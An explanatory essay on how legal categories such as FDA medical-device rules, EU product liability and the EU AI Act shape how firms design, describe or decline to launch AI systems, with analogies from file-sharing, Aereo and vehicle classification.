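# How legal categories influence the way AI systems are designed

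## How a legal category attaches duties to a design

*Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in September 2022, treated a program as a medical device if it recommended one particular treatment to a doctor. A program that listed several treatments could stay outside the device rules, so a developer who wanted to avoid those rules had to show the doctor a list, even where only one treatment suited the patient. The FDA relaxed this policy in a 2026 revision of the guidance.

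A legal category is a class that the law defines, such as "medical device" or "product", and it determines which duties and liabilities apply to the things in it. Lawmakers usually define the category by features of the thing itself, such as its inputs, its outputs or how it reaches the user. In an AI system, most of these features belong to the architecture, meaning how the system is built and delivered, including where it runs, who can inspect or alter it, and which tasks remain with a human. Developers choose the architecture, so a developer who dislikes the duties in one category can sometimes build, release or describe a system so that it falls into another. This issue arises for driver assistance, credit scoring, chatbots and downloadable models as much as for medical software. The result may be worse for the public, but it may also be better, because some categories have lighter duties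 on account of their safer designs.

### Negligence, strict liability and approval before sale

Negligence is liability that requires proof of a failure to take reasonable care. A person injured by an AI system must show what a careful developer would have done, that this developer did less, and that the shortfall caused the injury. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces the rule's use against distant manufacturers to MacPherson v. Buick, the 1916 case in which a New York court let an injured driver sue a carmaker with which he had no contract. The developer pays for its precautions, such as testing, documentation, and warnings, and pays damages if a court finds them inadequate. Victims bear the losses from accidents that happen despite reasonable care. They also bear the losses from many accidents that carelessness did cause, because the developer holds the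 evidence needed to prove it.

The European Commission tried to ease that problem in 2022 by proposing an AI Liability Directive, which would have given claimants better access to evidence and let courts presume causation unless the defendant rebutted it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, as Petruta Pirvan recounts in an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Member states' differing laws still govern fault-based claims. Members of the European Parliament still disagreed in October 2026 about bringing such rules back, as Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

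Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes even if the maker took every reasonable precaution. Sharkey sets out the reasons American courts gave for this rule in the mid-twentieth century, when the typical case was a soda bottle with a hairline fracture that exploded in a customer's face. The manufacturer can test and track its goods better than anyone else, it can spread losses through insurance or a slightly higher price, and the customer has little hope of proving what went wrong on the assembly line. In theory, a maker who expects to pay for accidents will add each precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents.

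Strict liability is less strict than its name suggests, because the claimant must still prove a defect. When the complaint is about the design rather than a faulty copy, most American courts now ask whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, a test close to negligence. This matters for AI because copies of a model are normally faithful to the original, so most complaints will be about the design or missing warnings.

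The European Union has had strict product liability since 1985 and updated the rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive covers software and AI, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It will make a firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money that the agent loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The article, from the French trade press, also reports that JPMorgan leaves losses of that kind with the customer.

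A regulator can also require evidence of safety before a product can be sold, as the FDA does for drugs and many medical devices. The developer then has to pay for studies, paperwork and specialist staff, and earns nothing from the product while it waits. The Cato Institute's *AI and Health Care* says this may cost millions of dollars and delay a product by years. Cato is a think tank that opposes much FDA review, and the burden varies widely between kinds of device. Approval generally doesn't replace liability, and people can still sue over drugs and devices that the FDA reviews. Sharkey favours combining regulation and liability for AI too, arguing that regulators know too little about a new technology to set good standards in advance, and that litigation forces the disclosure of information about risks.

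### Four design moves

The simplest way for a developer to avoid a category with heavy duties is to sell software without hardware. American courts have tended to reserve strict liability for tangible goods, so a developer who supplies only the program may be liable only for negligence. Sharkey thinks tangibility is a poor test for AI and would have courts ask instead who could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. The European directive already rules out much of this approach by naming software as a product.

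Hosted access keeps the model on the developer's servers, where customers reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). The developer can then argue that it provides a service rather than a product, so the claimant would again have to prove fault. However, a developer who runs every copy can monitor the model and fix problems, and manufacturers already owe some duties to warn after a sale. A court may well expect more of a host than of a seller who can no longer monitor the goods.

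A developer that releases a model openly gives up that control. It publishes the model's trained parameters, known as open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer may also avoid the duties of a commercial supplier and of the system's operator. The EU's 2024 directive, for instance, exempts free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside commercial activity. A developer can also argue that someone else's alterations caused the harm.

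Sharkey doubts that such an argument will always succeed. She cites Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries, in which the US Supreme Court held that the maker of a bare-metal turbine could have a duty to warn workers about asbestos parts that another company added later. She suggests that, by analogy, the maker of an image generator might have a duty to add a warning or a safeguard once it learns that users are training the system further on abusive pictures. The analogy is imperfect because the equipment in DeVries needed parts of that kind to work, whereas no image generator needs abusive training data.

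In advisory framing, the developer designs or describes the system as giving advice to a person who formally makes the decision, such as a doctor, a loan officer or a recruiter. In US medicine this can spare the developer FDA review altogether, because in 2016 Congress removed from the definition of a device certain software whose recommendations a health professional can review independently. It also lets the developer blame the person advised in a negligence suit. But people tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, a tendency called automation bias. If a doctor approves the output without questioning it, the software has in effect made the decision, but the doctor, who added nothing to it, still bears the duty of care.

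### The threshold effect

An invented example, with figures in millions of dollars, shows when such a move is profitable. A firm can build either of two designs that do the same job for customers. Design A falls in a strict category, where the firm spends 1 on compliance and pays for all the harm the system does, which it expects to be 4. Design B falls in a light category, where the firm spends nothing on compliance and pays for only a quarter of the harm, but the expected harm is 6.

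| | Design A | Design B | Design B, if safer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Compliance cost | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of harm the firm pays | all | a quarter | a quarter |
| Cost to the firm | 5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Total cost to society | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Design A costs the firm 5 and design B costs it 1.5. The firm will build B unless A earns at least 3.5 more, even though B costs society 6 and A only 5. Patients, passers-by or other people bear the remaining 4.5 of B's harm.

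In the last column, B's expected harm is 3 and everything else is unchanged. The firm still prefers B, by an even wider margin, but this time the public gains, because harm drops from 4 to 3 and the total cost from 5 to 3. The firm's motive in both versions is to avoid the strict category, so whether its choice is objectionable depends only on the facts about the two designs. The FDA's rule on lists could fit either column. The FDA reasoned in 2022 that a doctor who sees a single answer is more likely to accept it without weighing other information, which would make the list the safer design. But the list is the more dangerous design if it makes the best drug hard to pick out among worse ones.

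The general version needs four quantities for each design. Let R be the revenue that the design brings in, less the ordinary costs of building and running it. Let K be the cost of compliance, including approval and delay. Let H be the expected harm, that is, the size of each possible accident multiplied by its probability and summed. Let s be the share of that harm, between 0 and 1, that the firm expects to pay. The firm's profit is then R − K − sH, and with a subscript for each design it builds B when

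R_A − R_B < (K_A + s_A H_A) − (K_B + s_B H_B).

The right-hand side is the firm's saving from choosing B, which was 3.5 in the first version of the example. The cost to society of either design is K + H, whoever pays, so the firm's saving splits into two parts:

[(K_A + H_A) − (K_B + H_B)] + [(1 − s_B)H_B − (1 − s_A)H_A].

The first bracket is what society saves when the firm builds B. The second is the extra harm that B leaves with other people. In the first version the brackets equal −1 and 4.5, so the firm gains only by shifting harm to other people. With the safer B they equal 2 and 2.25, so a little under half of the firm's saving is also a saving for society.

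The threshold effect is the jump in a developer's costs when a small design change moves a system into a stricter category. If the change is small enough to leave the expected harm at the same H on both sides of the line, the jump is

(K_A − K_B) + (s_A − s_B)H.

With the example's shares and compliance costs and a harm of 4 on both sides, crossing the line adds 1 + 0.75 × 4, or 4, to the firm's costs. A firm that paid for whatever harm it did would face no jump, since a slightly riskier design would cost it slightly more. Under the category, a design that becomes more dangerous but stays on the light side costs the firm very little more. B's expected harm would have to reach 20, five times A's, before the two designs cost the firm the same.

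A small difference in what a program does can change how the law treats it. In a public briefing, transcribed in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff discussed a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past prescriptions. The agency will not enforce its medical device rules against the program if only one drug is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other statutory conditions. If the same program also analyses spectroscopy data (measurements of how a sample absorbs or emits light) to diagnose the infection, the rules apply in full.

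The example simplifies in two important ways. First, complying with a light category usually costs something. *Unpacking FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (Ackerman, Danzis and Kuhn, 2022) explains that when the FDA narrowed its exemption in 2022, it also asked developers of exempt software to describe their algorithms, data sets and validation studies to the doctor. Second, the designs are seldom equally useful. If A earns 2 more than B because customers get more out of it, the firm still builds B, and the public loses those 2 as well as the 1 in the table.

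A firm may also doubt that B will stay in its current category. Suppose that regulators or courts might move B into the strict category after launch, where it would cost the firm 7 (harm of 6 plus compliance of 1) instead of 1.5. If both designs bring in the same revenue, B still has the lower expected cost unless the chance of that move exceeds about 64 per cent. Makers of medical software have reason for this doubt. In January 2026 the FDA used enforcement discretion, which means it said it would not enforce a rule that still applies. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) stresses that the agency kept its old reading of the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, add that the FDA can withdraw the concession if it sees a need.

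### Changing the system, changing the description, or not launching

Only some of firms' responses to a legal category change the system they build, most plainly when they remove a function, add a human step or rearrange the output. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, reports in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025) that many makers of electronic medical records limited their software's features to avoid device regulation. The Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* describe developers who remove time-sensitive alerts and redesign what the clinician sees. Ackerman and colleagues warned within days of the list rule's publication that it might encourage developers to show several options where one was best. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), a commentary for clinicians, later asserted that developers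 had done so.

These accounts agree, and the incentive they describe is real, but they come mostly from people who wanted looser rules. Gottlieb names no company and gives no count. His article supports the claim that the law changed what some developers built, but it cannot show how many developers it affected or what happened to patients.

A firm can instead keep the system and change what it says about it. The FDA had sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, arguing that a blood-pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease and so makes the product a device even if the firm sells it for wellness. The agency's revised wellness policy of January 2026 largely abandons that position. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, a non-invasive sensor that estimates blood pressure can now avoid device regulation if the firm intends the reading solely for wellness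 and makes no claims about disease. The policy also rules out outputs that guide medical treatment and clinical-looking values that nobody has validated, so wording is not the only test. It still matters a great deal, and the law firm Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) advises companies to "tighten claims and messaging" to stay within the new boundaries.

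In the formula, a new description lowers K and perhaps s without changing the machine. The harm H may also stay the same, but it will rise if the firm drops tests that approval would have required, and it may fall if buyers who read "wellness" on the box trust the number less. A rewritten label is no evidence that an engineer did anything differently, so anyone who wants to know whether a category shaped a design has to treat these cases separately.

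The last response is not to launch, which is a firm's best choice when neither design would earn enough to cover its costs (R < K + sH for both). This protects the public from products whose harm exceeds their worth, but it also deprives the public of products that mostly benefit people who do not pay for them, because R excludes those benefits.

There is little evidence on how often legal duties stop a launch. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examined 91 abandoned AI systems from a public database of incidents and found that legal or regulatory concerns had contributed in 38 cases according to its text, or 37 according to its table. But organisations had already deployed 77 of the 91 systems before abandoning them, and the concerns were often about data protection or discrimination law, which a firm cannot avoid by redesigning a system to fit a less regulated category.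 The paper also surveyed practitioners, who could report projects that never reached the public. Legal concerns figured in one of the 17 cases they reported; poor data, weak performance and lack of money were far more common. This result casts some doubt on the Cato Institute's claim that many health-care developers never attempt FDA review, but 17 cases are too few to settle the matter, and a survey across all industries could easily miss a problem confined to medicine.

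## The argument that firms design around the law and safety suffers

A firm that goes ahead with a launch can still look for a version of the system that attracts fewer legal duties. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, argue that the European Union's AI Act gives firms good reason to do this, and that the public may well be worse off as a result. The Act puts its heaviest duties on the systems lawmakers consider riskiest. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 and add up to 17 per cent to development costs. Openly breaking the Act could cost far more, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide revenue. A firm facing both costs will want to keep to the Act's wording while avoiding the expense of its heaviest duties.

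Conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose is called avoision. It lies between avoidance, which is lawful, and evasion, which is not. Yew and colleagues count conduct as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against the Act's intent in some way, and leaves the firm better off than ordinary compliance would. Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests, which they mention as a parallel, does not meet the first condition because it broke the law.

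The test of intent is the hardest to apply. In the earlier example, the firm's choice of design B defeats the purpose of a safety law only if B is the more dangerous design. But the AI Act also has other purposes, such as innovation and fair competition. A firm could therefore meet all three tests for avoision without making any system more dangerous, for example by using the Act's research exemption to keep talented scientists away from its rivals.

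### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues sort the possible moves by how much of the Act the firm escapes. The most ambitious is to avoid all of the Act's duties by falling outside its scope. A firm might claim that its product is not an AI system, or that nobody uses the product's output in the EU.

A firm covered by the Act can try to qualify for an exemption. The Act exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, and it does not clearly exclude commercial research. A company could therefore label work aimed at the market as research, publish little of it, and do little to keep the resulting data out of its products. Yew and colleagues compare this with Japan's use of a research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. Firms could similarly claim the exemption for open-source systems while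 releasing too little for others to use.

The most modest strategy is to accept that the Act applies but aim for a category with lighter duties. A firm might present an educational product as a general-purpose model, or train a model with slightly less computing power than the threshold for stricter duties. It may also try to have another company count as the provider, the party that places the system on the market under its own name and bears most of the obligations.

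### The human veneer and the software veneer

A firm can take two of the routes out of the Act's scope by adding a layer to a system and leaving the rest unchanged. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The preamble explains autonomy as a degree of independence from human involvement.

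Suppose a public agency buys a model that decides which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. To make it look as though a human decides, the developer has the model only advise a clerk, who may ignore the advice and must press a button to open an investigation. The developer then argues that the system relies partly on a human and cannot act alone, so it has no autonomy and is not an AI system under the Act. If that argument succeeds, the developer escapes all the Act's duties, including the duty to help human overseers guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. But that bias makes the clerk a weak safeguard, so the model's mistakes may affect the same claimants as before.

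The argument has an obvious difficulty, because the Act's definition lists recommendations among the outputs of an AI system, and a model that only advises still produces recommendations. Yew and colleagues say only that the question is open, and they want lawmakers to state that the Act covers such arrangements. They also describe a version in which the model and the human are both outside the EU, and only the human's decision reaches people inside it. The Act's drafters partly foresaw this and extended the law to foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the EU. A firm using this arrangement would reply that people in the EU receive a person's decision, not the system's output.

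The software veneer relies on a different part of the preamble, which excludes traditional software and systems that follow rules written solely by people. Yew and colleagues give the example of a video search service. Several AI models label the speech, images and sound in each video. A conventional program then applies fixed rules to merge the labels into one tag, and only the tag goes to users in the EU. The firm can then describe the product as rule-based software. Yew and colleagues call this "reverse AI washing", because firms more often exaggerate the AI in what they sell. If a model mislabels a video, the error passes into the tag. A regulator could argue that rules applied to a model's guesses are only the last step of an AI system, but no court had interpreted the Act when the paper appeared.

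### File-sharing after Napster

Yew and colleagues cite older cases from other fields to show that firms do behave this way, the best documented of which is file-sharing. Wu (2003), in *When Code Isn't Law*, argued that computer code can reduce the burden a law places on people, much as a tax lawyer does. A group that dislikes a law can try to change it, usually by lobbying, but lobbying takes organisation. Music fans were scattered and unorganised, but some of them could write programs. In Wu's account, the programmer looks for a gap between what a law aims to cover and what it reaches in practice, then designs software that moves people's behaviour into that gap.

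In copyright, the gap came from the law's reliance on intermediaries. Rights-holders seldom sued people who copied music at home, because they could sue the few businesses able to copy and distribute it on a large scale. Napster, released in June 1999, left the songs on its users' computers but kept a central server that indexed them and connected users to each other. The record companies sued that December. They won largely because Napster could have blocked the people who supplied infringing files.

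Gnutella, released in March 2000, had no central index. Each computer passed search requests on to others, so there was no central company that could be sued or could block users. This design made the network fragile. Gnutella crashed in July 2000 under an influx of Napster users and stayed unusable for more than a month. It also could not make its anonymous users contribute, and researchers at Xerox found that almost 70 per cent of them shared no files. FastTrack, a rival network used by the programs KaZaA and Grokster, worked better because it gave extra duties to users with fast connections and kept a central server for logins. By late 2001 it had two to four million people online at a time.

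The redesign succeeded in the lower courts. In 2003 a federal judge ruled for Grokster and for StreamCast, which distributed a similar program called Morpheus. He found that users could have kept sharing files with little interruption if either firm had switched off all its computers. The Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2005. Under its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a distributor is liable for users' infringement if it promotes its product for that purpose, even if the product also has lawful uses. The Court inferred that purpose mainly from how the firms did business. They had courted Napster's former users, they earned more from advertising as use grew, and neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files. The teaching text *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability* reports that the lower court then held that StreamCast had induced infringement.

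The Supreme Court returned to the subject in March 2026, in Sony Music's case against the internet provider Cox. A service now counts as contributing to infringement only if it induced the infringement or is tailored to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Justice Sotomayor argued separately for keeping a broader test based on material contribution, according to the American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). A firm that gives up control over its users and avoids encouraging them to infringe probably has a stronger defence now than Grokster had.

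File-sharing shows how a liability rule can make a technology harder to govern. The courts held Napster liable because it could intervene, so its successors gave up that ability, and afterwards nobody could remove a song from the network. But the Supreme Court noted that decentralisation also saved the cost of servers and kept a network running when one machine failed, and that universities and government agencies used it for those reasons.

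Wu thought copyright was unusually easy to avoid because it depended on intermediaries and had little moral support from the public. In a survey in 2000, 78 per cent of people who downloaded music did not regard downloading as stealing. Most laws do not have both weaknesses. A hospital that buys diagnostic software, for example, has an address and a legal department, and it cannot hide among anonymous users.

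### Aereo's antennas and Chrysler's light truck

Aereo, an American start-up that streamed broadcast television over the internet, designed its hardware around the legal distinction between public and private performances. It installed thousands of antennas the size of a dime, assigned one to each customer who was watching, and made each customer a separate copy of the programme, although a single antenna and one recording of each programme could have served them all. American copyright law requires permission to perform a work "to the public". In 2008 an appeals court had allowed a cable company to offer a remote video recorder that played each customer's own copy back to that customer alone. Aereo argued that its transmissions were private in the same way and that it only supplied the equipment.

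Denny Chin, an appeals judge who dissented from an early ruling in Aereo's favor, called the system a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance". The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo 6–3 in 2014. The majority reasoned that Congress had rewritten the law in 1976 to cover cable television, and that Aereo was so much like a cable company that its hidden engineering made no difference. Justice Scalia's dissent argued that resemblance to cable was too vague a test. Aereo filed for bankruptcy a few months later. Its duplicate antennas and copies had done little for viewers and had kept the company in business for less than three years.

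Yew and colleagues cite Chrysler's 2001 PT Cruiser as an example of moving a product into a less strictly regulated category. It looked like a small family car, but Chrysler designed it to count as a light truck, a class with looser fuel-economy standards. Yew and colleagues attribute the classification to the distance between its wheels, but the removable rear seats were probably more important, because the federal definition of a light truck then included vehicles whose seats could be taken out to leave a flat cargo floor. The removable seats cost Chrysler little and made the car more useful to buyers. From the 2012 model year, regulators applied that part of the definition only to vehicles with at least three rows of seats.

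Yew and colleagues add that Chrysler imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the seats to avoid a tax on imported trucks. The company seems to have been Ford, which shipped Transit Connect vans to the United States with rear seats and removed the seats after customs. Ford installed them because the duty was 2.5 per cent on a passenger vehicle and 25 per cent on a cargo van. An appeals court ruled in 2019 that the vans were cargo vehicles when imported, and in 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims.

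A court case or a change of rules eventually ended the legal advantage of each of these designs, but in Ford's case that took about ten years, and a firm can earn a good deal in that time. These examples are also well known because of how they ended, so they don't show how often redesigns that attract less attention succeed.

### Humans added for legal reasons

There is evidence much closer to AI that the law can encourage firms to add a person for show. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) shows that existing law often rewards a firm or agency for putting a person into an automated decision, whether or not the person improves it. The person's presence may keep the system out of a regulated class, give the courts someone else to blame, or protect the decision from a procedural challenge.

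Their clearest example of the first reward is Sepsis Watch, a program that Duke University developed to warn hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers reported working closely with regulatory officials to ensure that it qualified as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. So they had the legal category in mind, but they did not report what they would have built otherwise. Consulting officials in advance also suggests that they were not hiding anything.

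The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, creates a similar incentive. It places extra duties on decisions with significant effects that are based "solely" on automated processing, and some scholars think that even a nominal human reviewer is enough to avoid them. Under official guidance, however, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and someone who routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result does not count. If courts follow this guidance, firms can avoid the extra duties only by giving reviewers real influence over decisions.

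A firm that wants to shift blame to a person, such as a doctor who accepts a program's wrong diagnosis, may not need that person to have any real power. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Crootof and colleagues think the chance to pass on liability discourages developers from building programs that make diagnoses alone. IDx-DR is one of the few programs that do, and the company behind it carries malpractice insurance for that reason.

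Crootof and colleagues blame lawmakers as much as firms. They argue that legislators often add a human to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses without considering how the two will work together. Price has since argued that oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians, as The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports. He finds that clinicians are often unavailable or ineffective in this role, according to Michigan Law, where he teaches. If he is right, a law that requires a human reviewer can produce as little real oversight as a firm that adds one to escape the law.

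### Liability that discourages repairs

Liability rules can also reward a developer for leaving a known problem alone. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) describes how this could happen with chatbots. In the United States, Section 230 protects online services from most liability for what other people write. A chatbot that only quoted web pages word for word might have that protection even if a passage encouraged suicide. If the developer then uses human feedback to train the model to write something safer, the new words are no longer someone else's, so the developer may lose its immunity. A claimant could also use the training to prove that the developer knew about the danger, and defamation claims often require proof of what the defendant knew.

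Broader liability would create other bad incentives. A developer that had to pay for every falsehood about a person, and could not predict which falsehoods its model would produce, might train the model to produce only favorable statements about people or to avoid discussing them. Users would also lose true information, such as a warning about a sexual predator. Where liability requires recklessness, the developer has a reason not to examine its model's output. Under a negligence rule, it may spend money on boilerplate warnings when spending it on accuracy would do more good, and then argue that nobody could reasonably have relied on the answers. In the earlier formula, these responses lower s, the share of the harm that the firm pays for, but may not lower H, the harm itself.

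Henderson and colleagues derive all this from legal doctrine, not from observing developers. Training with human feedback also makes a chatbot more useful, and developers have kept using it despite the legal risk. The doctrine also has some safeguards. Such training may count as reasonable care in a negligence case, and courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Henderson and colleagues propose making a developer liable for false speech only if it had not used standard methods to reduce such speech, so that trying to fix the problem would no longer count against the developer.

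### What firms have done so far

The main weakness of the pessimistic view is its heavy reliance on analogy. Yew and colleagues concede that little had been documented about anyone avoiding the AI Act in these ways, because the law was new and firms were still working out how to respond. They also accept that courts may close some of the routes they describe, and that loopholes sometimes lead to useful inventions. Many of the Act's duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed those for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Firms may already be redesigning their systems in anticipation, but they have little reason to announce it.

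Later work has added more evidence of motive than of harm. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, apply Wu's idea to encryption, synthetic data, and federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without collecting their data in one place. They argue that firms can use each to try to move data outside privacy laws. For example, a messaging company that cannot read its users' messages avoids the expense of giving them to the authorities. But the same encryption protects users from thieves and from the company itself. Yew and Judge explicitly do not assess whether these technologies protect people, so their examples do not show whether safety suffered.

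When Google was sued under an Illinois law on biometric data, such as measurements of faces, it argued that the law did not apply because the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. Yew and colleagues note that the court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from within the state. They give no evidence that Google had placed its servers with this law in mind.

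Some software developers openly recommend adding a human reviewer to meet legal requirements. *The 21st Century Cures Act, Expressed in Go*, an undated post on a personal blog, advises having a person review every consequential recommendation. The post says this one feature can satisfy both the American exemption for medical software and the GDPR: "Build it once, satisfy both." It also has the system record each reviewer's decision. An auditor could use this log to check whether the reviewers ever disagree with the machine.

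## Three replies: the lines work, the lines are too strict, or cost decides

A developer who adds a human reviewer to qualify for an exemption may be doing exactly what lawmakers wanted. Legislatures often attach lighter duties to a design they prefer, hoping that firms will change their products to qualify. People who see legal categories this way don't object when a firm designs a product to fit one, provided the feature lawmakers chose makes the product safer. Other critics of the pessimistic view think the lines are in the wrong place and keep better designs off the market. Still others doubt that the lines matter much, because firms build what they can afford and what customers will buy.

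### Exemptions as steering

The American exemption for software that advises doctors is an attempt to steer how that software is designed. Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, explain that Congress exempted such software only if its maker intends doctors to be able to review the basis for its recommendations. In their reading, Congress had decided that a doctor who can understand a program and overrule it adds a significant layer of safety. In its 2017 draft guidance, the FDA added that doctors cannot properly evaluate a recommendation based on non-public information. Evans and Ossorio call this "a strong nudge" for developers to open their data to the doctors who use their products. They also considered whether medical privacy law would prevent this, and concluded that it lets a doctor see other patients'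 data for treatment.

The EU's AI Act treats open models in a similar way. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) describes the exemption. The provider of a general-purpose model must normally write technical documentation and instructions for firms that build on it. The provider of a free, open-source model needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. To qualify, the provider must let others use and modify the model, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture. Outsiders can then study the model, which makes some of the paperwork less necessary.

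Steering improves safety only if the rewarded feature reduces harm, and even a doctor's power to overrule a program does not always do so. Evans and Ossorio note that doctors widely disregard the warnings on drug labels, so a doctor who overrules a program that flags a dangerous combination of drugs may leave the patient worse off. Overruling the program may help when the doctor has information about the patient that the program lacks. The value of the override depends on how well the developer has validated the program and how much the doctor knows about the problem, but neither affects whether the exemption applies.

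The feature must also be hard to fake. Suppose a genuine explanation costs a developer c more than a superficial one that would win the same exemption, and prevents expected harm of D. Let s again be the share of harm that the firm pays, q the chance that a regulator detects the fake, and F what detection would cost the firm. The firm will build the genuine version only if

c < sD + qF.

If c is $1 million, s is a quarter and nobody checks (q = 0), the firm will pay for the genuine explanation only if it prevents more than $4 million of harm. The public would gain if it prevented more than $1 million. The exemption can also lower s. According to Evans and Ossorio, when doctors rely on a program in a way its label warns against, the doctors are generally liable for injuries, not the manufacturer.

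Evans and Ossorio feared that q would be close to zero. The statutory test is what the manufacturer intends, and the FDA has usually had to accept the manufacturer's own statements about that, even where it had evidence of misuse. A label telling doctors to verify every recommendation might therefore be enough. The FDA can reject a stated intention that is impossible to fulfil, but to do so for software, it would need a standard for what doctors can understand. Evans and Ossorio suggest that it might limit the number of variables in an explanation, or have developers show their program's output to a panel of doctors and ask whether it makes sense. The FDA's 2022 guidance did neither, although by requesting descriptions of algorithms and validation studies, it made a bare label less likely to be enough.

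Language models have since made explanations much easier to imitate. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (Xu, 2026) points out that when a model explains its recommendation, the explanation is simply more output and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The model may also invent a citation, or cite a real source that does not support the claim. In a hypothetical example from the article, an 82-year-old patient meets all three criteria for a reduced dose of a blood thinner, when two would be enough. The program recommends the full dose and cites a guideline that does not exist, and a busy doctor approves it. A program that displayed the real dosing rule beside the patient's age, weight and kidney results would let the doctor catch the error in seconds. Both programs offer a basis for review, but only the second makes the patient safer. The article is theoretical and does not estimate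 how often doctors encounter misleading explanations.

A release can also look open without qualifying for the Act's exemption. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that uploading a model to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, is not enough by itself. They cite earlier research which found that fewer than half of the models there had even a descriptive page, known as a card. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who use open models, found that users care more about what they can do with the weights than about formal definitions of openness. It concludes that partly open releases can still support other people's work. But a model that is useful to hobbyists may be no easier to check for dangers.

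### Gottlieb's case that the lines are too strict

Evans and Ossorio also worried about the opposite mistake. If the FDA treated all but the simplest programs as impossible to explain, software that repeats published guidelines would reach the market quickly, while software that learns from real patients' results would face long delays. Developers of the more advanced programs would also have little reason to invest in better explanations.

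Gottlieb developed this criticism in a February 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*. He starts from the policies the FDA issued while he was commissioner, which exempted software that informed doctors without making explicit treatment recommendations. The 2022 guidance was stricter about urgent decisions and programs that combine information from several sources. Gottlieb fears that adding one such AI function to an electronic medical record could turn the whole system into a medical device that needs FDA review.

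Gottlieb says that many makers of record systems had already left out analytical tools to avoid this kind of regulation. Other companies often built the missing functions as separate devices, which hospitals bought and connected to their records as modules. He thinks this was tolerable when a tool did one narrow job, such as analysing laboratory results, but expects it to work badly for AI whose main value lies in drawing on the whole record. He cites a study in which ChatGPT reasoned better than the doctors, but giving doctors access to it did not significantly improve their decisions. He attributes this partly to their having to use the chatbot in a separate window. But the result would have been much the same if the doctors had distrusted the chatbot's advice.

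Gottlieb would exempt tools that add to a doctor's information without making autonomous decisions. Companies that make health-record software could sell these tools without prior review if they met FDA criteria for design and validation, and the agency would then use data from real patients to check that the tools improved care. He has some support on the legal question. Jeffrey Senger, a former acting chief counsel of the FDA, told RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, that the agency had invented the distinction between urgent and other decisions, since it does not appear in the 2016 Act.

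The factual claim is much weaker, because Gottlieb asserts the pattern without measuring it. It is also unclear which rule he blames. The article links the missing features to the limits Congress set in 2016 and treats further omissions under the 2022 guidance as a future risk. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, attributed the missing features to the 2022 guidance. If they were already missing before that guidance, a return to the policies of 2017 to 2019 might not bring them back. According to the same report, Gottlieb was a partner in a venture capital firm and sat on the board of Tempus AI, so he had a financial interest in the sector as well as experience regulating it.

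Not every maker of medical record systems held back. Epic built in a tool to predict sepsis, and many hospitals adopted it. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA completed its stricter guidance after a study found that the tool predicted sepsis poorly. An inaccurate built-in tool can therefore be worse than no tool if doctors come to depend on it.

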